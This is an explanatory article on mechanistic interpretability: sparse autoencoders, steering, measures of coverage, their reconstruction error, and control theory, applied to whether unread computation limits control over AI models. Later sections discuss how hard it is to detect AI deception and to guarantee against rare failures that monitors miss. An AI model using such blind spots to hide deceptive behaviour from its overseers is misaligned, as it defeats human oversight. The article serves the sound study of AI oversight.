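# How much of an AI model's computation humans can read, and whether this limits control from the inside

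## Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a neural network to try to work out how it produces its outputs. For large language models, which power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, much of this work centres on features. A feature is a pattern in the internal numbers that researchers propose as a unit the model uses. They often describe it in words, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code". Researchers can detect a feature while the model runs. They can also strengthen or weaken it and watch the output change, which they call steering.

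An operator could use such features, each with a label, to see how active they are and turn them up or down. No current method turns all of a model's internal activity into features, so the operator could not adjust all of it this way. On one view, control through readable features cannot exceed the share of the computation that those features cover (the ceiling claim). Judging this claim requires some knowledge of what adjusting a feature acts on and what "share" could mean.

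### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). These models share a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the positions of other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) part works on one position at a time, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

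Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, a list of numbers kept at each token position. Every layer reads this list and adds its result to it, so the list at any depth is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the earlier layers added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The list has hundreds of entries, or dimensions, in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the list of numbers the model holds at one layer while it processes one token.

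Reading the entries of the residual stream one at a time reveals little. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no particular reason for any single entry to mean something. If the stream carries readable concepts, they should correspond to directions, which are particular mixtures of entries.

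### Why directions, and why so many

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, older systems that assign one vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) also support the hypothesis by arguing that most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so if a concept has its own direction, a later layer can check for it with a single weighted sum.

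How widely the hypothesis holds is less clear. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. Days of the week and months are hard to reconcile with the strong version. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers have found them arranged around circles in two-dimensional planes, though what the circles consist of is still in dispute. Steering a single feature along one direction requires only the weak version to be true, but steering every feature this way would require something close to the strong version.

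A space of 1,000 dimensions holds at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model could presumably use many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store the extra features along directions that are only almost at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions. The networks kept only five features when all of them were often active, and stored more as the features became rarer. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

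Shi and colleagues work through a still smaller case, with two on/off features in a single number h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. If we read a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second, we are wrong only when both are on, because they cancel to zero. If each is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and this rule captures about 99% of each feature's variance. A purely linear readout, which has no cutoff at zero, captures only half the variance, however rare the features are.

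### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, researchers can try to recover that set. To do this, they train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), leaving the language model unchanged. The SAE processes an activation x in two steps.

Encoder: z = ReLU(Ex + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix E has one row for each feature, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result, z, is the sparse code. It has one entry per feature, far more entries than x has, and nearly all of them are zero. Column i of the matrix D is the direction of feature i, written dᵢ, and has length 1. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the following quantity small on average over many activations:

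loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the code, and λ sets the balance between them. As a side effect, the second term shrinks the values of the features that stay on. Later designs replace this term. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest entries of the code, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate cutoff for each feature and penalise the number of active features. L0 is the number of active features, averaged over many activations.

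Researchers train SAEs for accuracy and sparsity and hope that understandable features come out, since nothing in the loss measures meaning. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call this objective a proxy for what they want. They applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model made by the AI company Anthropic. They trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway up the model, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the nominal number of features can be quite misleading.

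Three dimensions are enough to see what an SAE leaves behind. Take the activation x = (3, 2, 1), and two features with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the constants be zero and let the encoder read along the same two directions. Then z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which gives

x̂ = 3d₁ + 2d₂ = (3, 1.2, 1.6)

e = x − x̂ = (0, 0.8, −0.6)

The leftover e is the reconstruction error. Its squared length is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and that of x is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the SAE misses 1/14, or about 7%, of this activation's squared length. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) use "dark matter" for what SAEs leave unexplained.

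Papers usually report a different figure, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). It compares the errors with how much the activations vary, and for that one needs many activations:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − FVU. Suppose the data contain one other activation, (1, 0, 0), which d₁ rebuilds perfectly. The average activation is then (2, 1, 0.5), and each of the two activations lies at a squared distance of 2.25 from it. The errors add up to 1 and the squared distances to 4.5, so FVU is 22% and FVE is 78%. The earlier figure of 7% was lower than this FVU because it compared the error with x's full squared length, whereas FVU counts only variation around the average. For the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, FVE was at least 65%.

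### From a feature to a dial

The direction that helps rebuild an activation can also alter it. To steer, one adds a multiple of the direction to the activation and lets the later layers continue from the new numbers:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

A positive α turns the feature up and a negative α turns it down. Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out when comparing it with other ways of adapting a model.

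Templeton and colleagues used a variant called clamping, which holds a feature at a chosen value v regardless of the text. At every token position, they split x into the reconstruction and the leftover, overwrite zᵢ with v, and add the leftover back unchanged. This is equivalent to the formula above with α = v − zᵢ. In the three-dimensional example, clamping the second feature at 6 adds 4d₂ and gives (3, 4.4, 4.2). Later layers still receive the leftover, (0, 0.8, −0.6), so steering can work even where the SAE reconstructs x poorly. However, the operator has no label for the leftover and no feature with which to adjust it.

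The best-known example of steering dates from May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic made a version called *Golden Gate Claude* public for 24 hours, and it mentioned the bridge in its replies to most questions, even when the bridge was irrelevant.

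Directions can also come from labelled examples instead of an SAE. Researchers collect texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, average the model's activations over each group, and subtract one average from the other. Someone has to think of each concept and gather examples of it, whereas an SAE supplies millions of candidates at once. But this method can in principle produce a steering direction for something that an SAE has missed. The subtraction also picks up any other differences between the groups, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) names superposition as one reason why the resulting direction may be contaminated. Using only one or two examples, Templeton and colleagues got useful steering directions in two of seven cases in which SAE features had worked, though they expected the method to do better with more data.

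Neurons are a third source. Each MLP neuron has a single activation value and writes to the residual stream along a fixed direction, so an operator can turn it up or down without training anything. A common criticism is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. SAE features mostly do not duplicate neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Some neurons do have a clear meaning, such as one that detects French text, but even these may have little effect on the model. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a French neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

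### Three measures of coverage

"How much of the model does the panel reach?" has more than one answer, because researchers measure coverage in different ways.

Variance coverage is FVE, the share of the variance in activations that the features reconstruct. It is easy to compute, but it weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses that direction.

Behavioural coverage is how much of its performance the model keeps when x̂ replaces x, this time with the leftover discarded. Performance usually means the loss on predicting the next token, where lower is better. A common scale puts the intact model at 100% and a model with the activation deleted at 0%. If the loss is 2.0 intact, 2.4 with reconstructions and 10 with the activation deleted, behavioural coverage is (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2.0) = 95%. This figure is flattering because deleting an activation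 damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.4 would be a serious setback. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the drop in performance from SAE errors in practice as significant.

Description coverage is the share of units whose written description correctly predicts when they are active or what they do. Labels are easy to generate. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model write one for each of 36,864 features from a single layer of SmolLM2, a small open model, based on the 16 passages on which each feature was most active. Many of the labels are clear, such as the one for references to keyboard shortcuts. Another covers file extensions, the "M" in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal", and it is hard to know what an operator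 would use that feature for.

Description coverage can be low even when every feature has a label, and the labels themselves need testing. Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to explain a feature and then predict its activity on text it had not seen when writing the explanation. A label fails if the feature fires when the concept is absent, or if it does not fire when the concept is present. They found the second failure much harder to measure.

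A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the others. If the later layers in the three-dimensional example use only the direction (0, 0.8, −0.6), variance coverage is 78% but behavioural coverage is zero, because the reconstruction contains nothing along that direction. Real SAEs can also use features to represent variation that hardly matters. In a case that Shi and colleagues take from work by Braun and others, an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output as well as its later activations had only two features in that cluster. A description of a feature can also be accurate even if the model never uses that feature.

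Whether a feature can be used to steer a model is a separate question. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. They put the claim that behaviour survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation on a different level from the claim that behaviour changes when someone intervenes on the feature, with no general rule that one implies the other.

The operator would perhaps most like to know what share of the model's concepts have a feature that can be adjusted. None of the three measures gives this share, because calculating it requires a count of all the concepts, and nobody has one. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. They estimated that extracting every feature at every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had.

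## The argument that unread computation limits control

Written out as an argument, the ceiling claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An operator has a dial only for a feature that someone has found and understood.
2. The rest of the computation also affects the model's behaviour.
3. So the operator's control cannot exceed the share of the computation that the found features cover.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives rough numbers for that share in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares the 30 million or so features found in Claude 3 Sonnet with the billion or more concepts that may exist in even a small model. That is at most 3%, and closer to 1% without the features that never fired in Templeton and colleagues' sample. Taken literally, the ceiling claim would then give Anthropic at most 3% of full control over the model. A first problem with this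 conclusion is that it compares two quantities with no common unit, so it is hard to say what 3% of full control would be.

The first premise combines two conditions, finding a feature and understanding it. Directions from labelled examples give researchers a dial even if they don't know how the model computes the concept. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives an older example, in which a heavy wheel turned through a spring is compared with an electrical circuit that has matching properties. If their middle parts are covered, no one can tell the two apart by testing them. Someone who knows how the output follows from the input could control either one without knowing which it was. "Understood" may therefore mean only knowing what the dial does to the output, in which case the first premise is close to trivial.

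The loss in performance from SAE errors is good evidence for the second premise in general terms, but the premise does not specify how much the leftover matters, or for which behaviours. A large part of an activation can be nearly irrelevant, like the high-variance direction Shi and colleagues discuss, and a small part could be decisive.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if an operator cannot offset an influence that they cannot adjust. A small calculation shows that this is not always true.

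### A worked example

Write an activation as x = Dz + e, the SAE's reconstruction (without the constant) plus its error. To keep the arithmetic short, let z be the value of one feature and e the amount of error along one direction. Suppose that later layers combine them into a score for how much the model flatters its user:

y = 2z + 3e

A score of zero means the model is candid, a positive score means flattery, and a negative score means needless harshness. If z = 1 and e = 0.4, then y = 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. The operator can set z but cannot change e.

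Setting z to 0 lowers y from 3.2 to 1.2, a drop of 62.5%, which is the share of the score the feature supplied. The ceiling claim is therefore right in this case for an operator who can only switch features off, which may be why it sounds plausible.

The operator can also set the feature below zero. At z = −0.6 (α = −1.6 in the steering formula), the feature contributes −1.2, which cancels the 1.2 from the error, so y = 0 and the flattery is gone. The error is still there, and the operator doesn't know what it represents. Adjusting the feature gives the operator complete control of the score, even though the feature accounts for only 62.5% of its original value.

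Choosing −0.6 is difficult because the right setting is z = −1.5e, and e changes from one token to the next. If the operator leaves z at −0.6 and e rises to 0.8, the score is back at 1.2. If e falls to 0, the score is −1.2 and the model becomes harsh. The operator therefore has to see either e or y, and seeing y is enough if they know the two coefficients. They can run the model once, read y = 3.2, subtract the 2 points that came from the feature, and run it again with the correct setting. They don't need a label for e to do this.

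The example assumes that the score is linear and that e stays fixed when z changes. It also assumes that the score depends on z, because if z's coefficient were zero, no setting of z would help. The SAE's encoder never produces the value −0.6, and a real model may respond badly to it.

Turning one dial also changes other scores. Suppose the model's usefulness is u = z + 2e, which starts at 1.8. Setting z to −0.6 lowers it to 0.2. To hold u at 1.8 and y at 0, the operator needs a second dial that affects the two scores in a different ratio from the first. In a linear system, setting k scores independently takes at least k dials. This limit depends on how many scores the operator wants to control at once, not on how many features remain unfound.

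### Causing, suppressing and ruling out a behaviour

How much the operator must know depends on what they want, and causing a behaviour requires the least knowledge. Suppose the operator wants a score of at least 3 and knows only that e lies between −1 and 1. Setting z to 3 puts y between 3 and 9, so the operator can ignore e. The Golden Gate Bridge feature worked the same way, despite the features that Templeton and colleagues had missed.

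Suppressing a behaviour is harder if the model has to remain usable. An operator who sets z to −2 eliminates flattery for every e between −1 and 1, but the score then lies between −7 and −1 and the model is harsh to everyone. To keep y close to zero, either the error must stay small or the operator must read e or y continuously. A modest share of unread computation may be tolerable here, because an occasional miss on an ordinary input is a nuisance the operator can correct.

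To guarantee that a behaviour is absent, the operator has to account for every possible input, including those that nobody has tried. This does not strictly require reading all of e. With z = 0, an error that never exceeds 0.1 in size keeps y within 0.3 of zero, whatever the error represents. The guarantee requires a bound on the worst case, but the usual measures of coverage are averages. An error of size 0.1 on every input has a mean squared error of 0.01, and so does an error of 0 on 9,999 inputs and 10 on one more, so a reconstruction score cannot distinguish them. With z = 0, the largest y is 0.3 in the first case and 30 in the second.

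Testing the model's outputs has the same weakness. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, notes that current techniques search for inputs on which a model behaves catastrophically. There may be too many possible inputs for a search to find every catastrophic one. The argument that unread computation limits control is most convincing for guarantees, because a single unread pathway that becomes active on one input in a billion is enough to break a guarantee.

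### What control theory proves

In the early 1960s, control engineers distinguished between controlling a system and observing it. A system is controllable if its inputs can bring it to any desired state, and observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963), Kalman showed that the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. Gilbert's *Controllability and Observability* (1963) proved that any linear system can be divided into up to four parts according to these two properties. Friedland's textbook chapter, also titled *Controllability and Observability*, describes one of the four parts as affected by the input but invisible in the output.

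Kalman showed that a linear system can have a part that an operator can influence but not observe, so control does not always require observation. To move that part to a chosen state, however, the operator must know its starting state or use an input that works from any starting state. Kalman's result covers linear systems, and language models are not linear. "Observable" in this theory also means only that someone could calculate the state, so a quantity can be observable even if humans have no name for it.

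The nearest thing to a proved ceiling appears in Touchette and Lloyd (2004), *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. They measure control by how far a controller reduces the entropy of a system, which is the uncertainty about its state in bits. Some controllers act without looking, and Touchette and Lloyd compare these to a throttle or a hand brake. Others choose their action after observing the state. For any controller,

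ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A)

Here ΔH is the reduction in entropy, ΔH_blind is the largest reduction any controller could achieve without observing the system, and I(X; A) is the number of bits that the action A shares with the initial state X. In their simplest case, the system is a coin that the controller may turn over or leave alone. A blind controller cannot reduce the uncertainty, but one that sees the coin can turn over every tail, so one bit of observation removes one bit of uncertainty.

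The flattery score behaves in the same way. If e is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, then y has four equally likely values for any fixed z, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. To make y zero every time, the operator needs 2 bits of information, enough to identify the value of e, and no more. This is true even if the rest of the activation contains thousands of numbers that nobody can read, as long as they do not affect y. The bound also counts information from any source, including the model's output, so it does not limit control to the share of features that people have labelled.

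Partial information can nevertheless give less than a proportional share of control. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), an explanation of the theorem, describes a game in which a computer secretly draws five random bits and a player guesses them. A correct guess resets the output to all zeros, and a wrong one leaves the string unchanged. A player who sees none of the bits can at best reduce the uncertainty about the output to 4.94 bits. Seeing two of the five bits lowers this to 4.63, and seeing all five lowers it to zero. Seeing two fifths of the bits therefore gives about 6% of the possible improvement over blind play. In a task like this, an operator who could read 40% of the relevant state would have far less than 40% of the control.

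Ashby's law of requisite variety concerns the number of responses a controller has. In a collection kept by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby states it as "only variety can destroy variety". If e has four possible values and the dial has two settings, y must take at least two values, whichever settings the operator chooses. But a dial that turns smoothly has many settings, so one feature may supply all the variety that a single score requires. Ashby also did not think that regulation required complete knowledge. According to Psych Safety's summary of *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the book includes the case of a very large system that people must regulate without ever fully knowing it.

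The theorem that sounds most favourable to the ceiling claim is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They define a regulator as optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same system state in two ways that lead to different outcomes is not optimal, because shifting probability towards the more common outcome would reduce the entropy. All of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator could always use just one of them. The simpler regulator's response is a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

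This definition of "model" is broad. The rule z = −1.5e meets it, yet a simple circuit could follow that rule without representing what e means. John Wentworth objects in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that only copied the system's state would also count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator knows that state perfectly. Conant and Ashby accept that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), but the model in it is an interpretation that an observer supplies, and it may be trivial.

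Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator must act optimally, keep as little information as possible, and later receive information that could assign it any of a wide range of tasks. It must therefore keep everything about the system that could matter to any of those tasks. This suggests that the ceiling claim is more defensible if limited to operators who must be ready to control any behaviour. They may need to read nearly everything relevant, though controlling one known behaviour may require reading very little.

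Conant and Ashby also distinguish between responding to an error and responding to its cause before the error occurs. A cow's brain triggers heat production when its blood temperature falls, but nerves in the skin detect cold air and start the response before any fall. Reading y is like waiting for the blood to cool, while reading e is like detecting the cold air. An operator who can run a model, inspect its answer and discard it avoids some of the harm of waiting for an error. This does not work if the harm becomes visible only long after the model has acted.

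### The dispute among researchers

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither reading a model's internals nor testing its outputs is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. Sparse autoencoders have errors, there is no ground truth for checking an explanation, and models seem to contain a long tail of messy special-purpose rules alongside cleaner structure. Showing that a model has no mechanism for deception is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough. Nanda guesses that important capabilities such as deception lie in the cleaner part, but isn't sure.

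This argument concerns detection and guarantees, and it still allows plenty of useful control. Nanda recommends interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, which adds value if it fails in different cases from the others. In a later interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda also doubted that any other method could guarantee that a model was not deceptive. By December 2025 Nanda's team had turned from full reverse-engineering to methods it could test on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) draws on work at Anthropic in which simple steering did better than more complex methods.

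One reply to Nanda's essay proposes running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out whatever might be hidden in the remaining 0.1%. In the worked example, this means discarding e, so that y = 2z and switching the feature off gives exactly zero. Everything useful that e contributed would also be lost. Another commenter doubted that researchers were close to this point, saying that existing explanations account for no more than about 20 to 50% of the small parts of models that they address. Nanda objected that the reconstruction may not be as well understood as it looks. The exact values of the features could carry extra information, some features may be mislabeled, and many rules that make sense one at a time could combine into something unexpected. If that is right, even perfect variance coverage would not provide a guarantee.

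AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that people can control a large model even if they continue to understand only a small part of its computation. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Compression would also drop the edge cases, where they think risks often arise. They compare models to the weather, which meteorologists study without following each molecule. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a broad trait, such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

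A few well-placed levers might give control even when most of the computation is unread. A driver can stop a car with a hand brake without knowing how the engine works, because the brake acts on the wheels and all the engine's power has to pass through them. Similarly, every important route to a behaviour in a language model would have to pass through the lever. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which they take as support for studying broad patterns. But the same redundancy could let another route produce a behaviour after an operator has blocked one. Their point about edge cases also applies to levers, since a direction that researchers derive from typical examples of honesty may fail on unusual ones. Levers seem to be a good answer to the claim that unread computation limits control when the goal is to cause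 a behaviour, and often when it is to suppress one, but a weak answer when the goal is to rule a behaviour out.

Amodei is the most hopeful of the three about reading models, despite the estimate of a billion concepts. In April 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei says progress is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to look inside models and find what is wrong. On this view, reading more of a model gives people more control over it, but it does not follow that the unread part sets a maximum on control. Amodei lists economies and human brain development among the systems that people understand, and sometimes control, in principle but not in detail. Amodei also has a more ambitious hope, that seeing inside models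 might allow developers to block all jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), but guaranteeing this would require much more.

### What evidence would support the claim

To establish that unread computation limits control, researchers would need to show that the computation missing from a reconstruction affects the behaviour in question and that adjusting known features cannot compensate for it. A high reconstruction error alone would not be enough. Testing the features also matters, because coverage figures overstate how much an operator can control if a feature's label does not predict what adjusting that feature does.

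The argument that unread computation limits control depends partly on how many routes through a model's computation lead to a behaviour. It gains support if researchers block every route they have traced and the behaviour persists through others, and loses support if most behaviours pass through a few known points. Parts of a model's state that resist description in words support the argument only if they change the model's decisions in ways that an operator could neither measure nor counteract without a description. The same condition applies to superhuman systems, because a concept with no human name might still correspond to a direction in the model's activations that someone can find and adjust.

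Steering experiments are the most direct test of the strict claim. If it is true, control should rise with coverage across behaviours and never exceed it, and steering directions built from labelled examples should fail wherever the SAE has missed the concept. One direction that reliably controls a behaviour the SAE barely covers would refute the claim. Failure to steer such a behaviour would be weaker evidence for the claim, because the steering may have been too strong or the direction badly chosen.

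On deployed models, the relevant evidence would be a behaviour that developers suppressed in testing but that returned through computation they had not read. Such evidence is hard to collect for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that testing a detector requires examples of strategic deception that researchers are reasonably confident are genuine. Without them, researchers cannot tell whether a detector flags nothing because the model is honest or because the detector missed the deception.

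## How much sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

An SAE with more features usually rebuilds activations more accurately, but measurements since 2024 suggest that adding features can't remove all the error, at least for SAEs of the standard design. As researchers add features, the error falls quickly at first and then levels off well above zero. How much this matters to an operator depends on what the remaining error contains and whether the model uses it.

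### Scaling laws for SAEs

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4. The work dates from 2024, when GPT-4 was one of OpenAI's leading models, and the largest SAE had 16 million features. They used the residual stream five sixths of the way through the model and measured FVU, under the name of normalised mean squared error. Their results fit this curve:

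FVU = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

Here C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. At C = 0.00001, the formula gives an FVU of about 24%. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the second term by only 18%. If the curve held far beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining would still leave 14.6% of the variance unexplained.

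The constant 0.09 is the curve's floor, the error that would remain however much compute went into the SAE. Gao and colleagues say they were unsure at first whether there should be a floor, but including one made the curves fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain something other than sparse features. In the extreme case, this would be unstructured noise, which has no pattern for a dictionary to capture.

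A second formula, for SAEs trained until they stopped improving, has a floor that depends on k, the number of features active at once:

floor = 0.267 × k^(−0.085)

This gives 20% for k = 32 and 18% for k = 128. Allowing more active features improves accuracy somewhat but gives a person more to read for every token. The formula applies only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of dimensions in the activation. The two formulas give quite different values for the minimum error, which is a reason not to take either figure too literally.

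Larger models are also harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design. With k (the number of features active at once) fixed, larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, and enlarging the SAE reduced that error more slowly.

Gao and colleagues tested how these errors affect the model by replacing GPT-4's activations at that one layer with the largest SAE's reconstructions. The altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Prediction loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a modest rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in compute. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

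### What the error consists of

Engels and colleagues studied the error itself, using 329 public SAEs for three open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and ignored the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted their predictions on 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

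A weighted sum of the numbers in an activation predicted the size of the error well, accounting for 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. In most layers, simpler predictors, such as the token's identity or the number of active features, did much less well. Larger and smaller SAEs reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly.

Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the whole error vector, e, by multiplying the activation by a fitted matrix:

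e ≈ Bx

This prediction captured between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, and less for SAEs with larger dictionaries or more active features. The SAEs did shrink activations, making the reconstructions about 10% too short, but this was not the main cause of the result. Shrinkage alone would make the error a small copy of x, with a cosine similarity of 1 to x, whereas the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5.

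The earlier three-dimensional example shows why a linear function of the activation x can predict the SAE's error. The dictionary had no feature along the direction n = (0, 0.8, −0.6), so the SAE dropped the activation's component along n. The error was therefore always (x·n)n, which is linear in x. For x = (3, 2, 1), x·n is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the error is n itself. If a linear function predicts an SAE's error well, this suggests that the SAE is missing whole directions.

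A cutoff produces an error that no matrix can predict. If a JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to zero whenever its value is below 1, a value of 0.5 causes an error of 0.5, while a value of 3 causes no error. No fixed multiple of the feature's value gives both errors. Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part of the error that the matrix B fails to predict.

They had the most SAEs to compare at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For SAEs there with about 60 active features, Engels and colleagues fitted the following curve, where W is the number of features in the dictionary:

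FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

The nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance across dictionary sizes, although the largest dictionary had roughly 60 times as many features as the smallest. The total error can therefore be divided into three parts. The part that shrinks as the dictionary grows comes from absent features. Linear error is the part that B can predict but a larger dictionary would not remove, which is 18.6% − 12.2% = 6.4% of the variance. The rest is nonlinear error.

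| Features in the dictionary | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 7.0% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25.6% |
| 1 million | 3.4% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22.0% |
| 10 million | 1.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 20.2% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the largest SAE had about 1 million features. On this curve, halving the absent features requires a dictionary about nine times as large. Reducing the total to 19% would require roughly 850 million features.

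### Whether the two kinds of error differ

The division would matter little if the nonlinear error were similar to everything B could predict, so Engels and colleagues looked for differences between the two.

One test tried to predict the squared length of each part of the error from a weighted sum of its components. The prediction can be exact if the part is a sum of on/off features at right angles to each other. Suppose one feature contributes 3 along its direction when it is on, and another contributes 2 along its own. With both on, the squared length is 9 + 4 = 13. Weighting the two components by 3 and 2 also gives 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13, and the same weights work when only one feature is on. The predictions were good for the linearly predictable error and notably worse for the nonlinear error. This suggests that the nonlinear error is not simply a collection of features that a bigger dictionary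 would capture.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part missed 59% of the variance, and the SAE for the linear part missed 54%. A language model's labels were about 5 percentage points more accurate for features from the linear part. Both differences are small, and both SAEs missed more than half of the variance.

Engels and colleagues replaced activations with reconstructions, added back one of the two parts of the error at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions recovered. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size. The model's output therefore depends on the nonlinear error, even though that part may be difficult to read.

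The source of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE introduces much of it, for example by assigning the wrong values to features it does contain. To check that their method could detect this, they built artificial data from SAE reconstructions, whose features they knew, and added noise at different points. Their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the SAE's output. The method did not work as expected on sums of random vectors, so it seems to rely on the data having the structure of real features.

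If they are right, some of the "dark matter" consists of mistakes made by the autoencoder rather than computation it fails to read. An operator would still have an inaccurate reading of the model, but the error would hide fewer concepts than its size suggests.

Better methods of choosing feature values have not fixed the problem so far. An SAE's encoder picks these values in one quick step. Engels and colleagues replaced this step with a slower search for the best combination, which reduced total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The search used the same dictionary, so the problem may be the feature directions. They had somewhat more success using the outputs of SAEs from earlier parts of the model, which predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

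### What the floor does and does not prove

The floor on reconstruction error is good evidence that enlarging an SAE, with everything else fixed, will not capture all of a model's activity. Two teams found such a floor in different families of models, and it is consistent with the finding that larger SAEs fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

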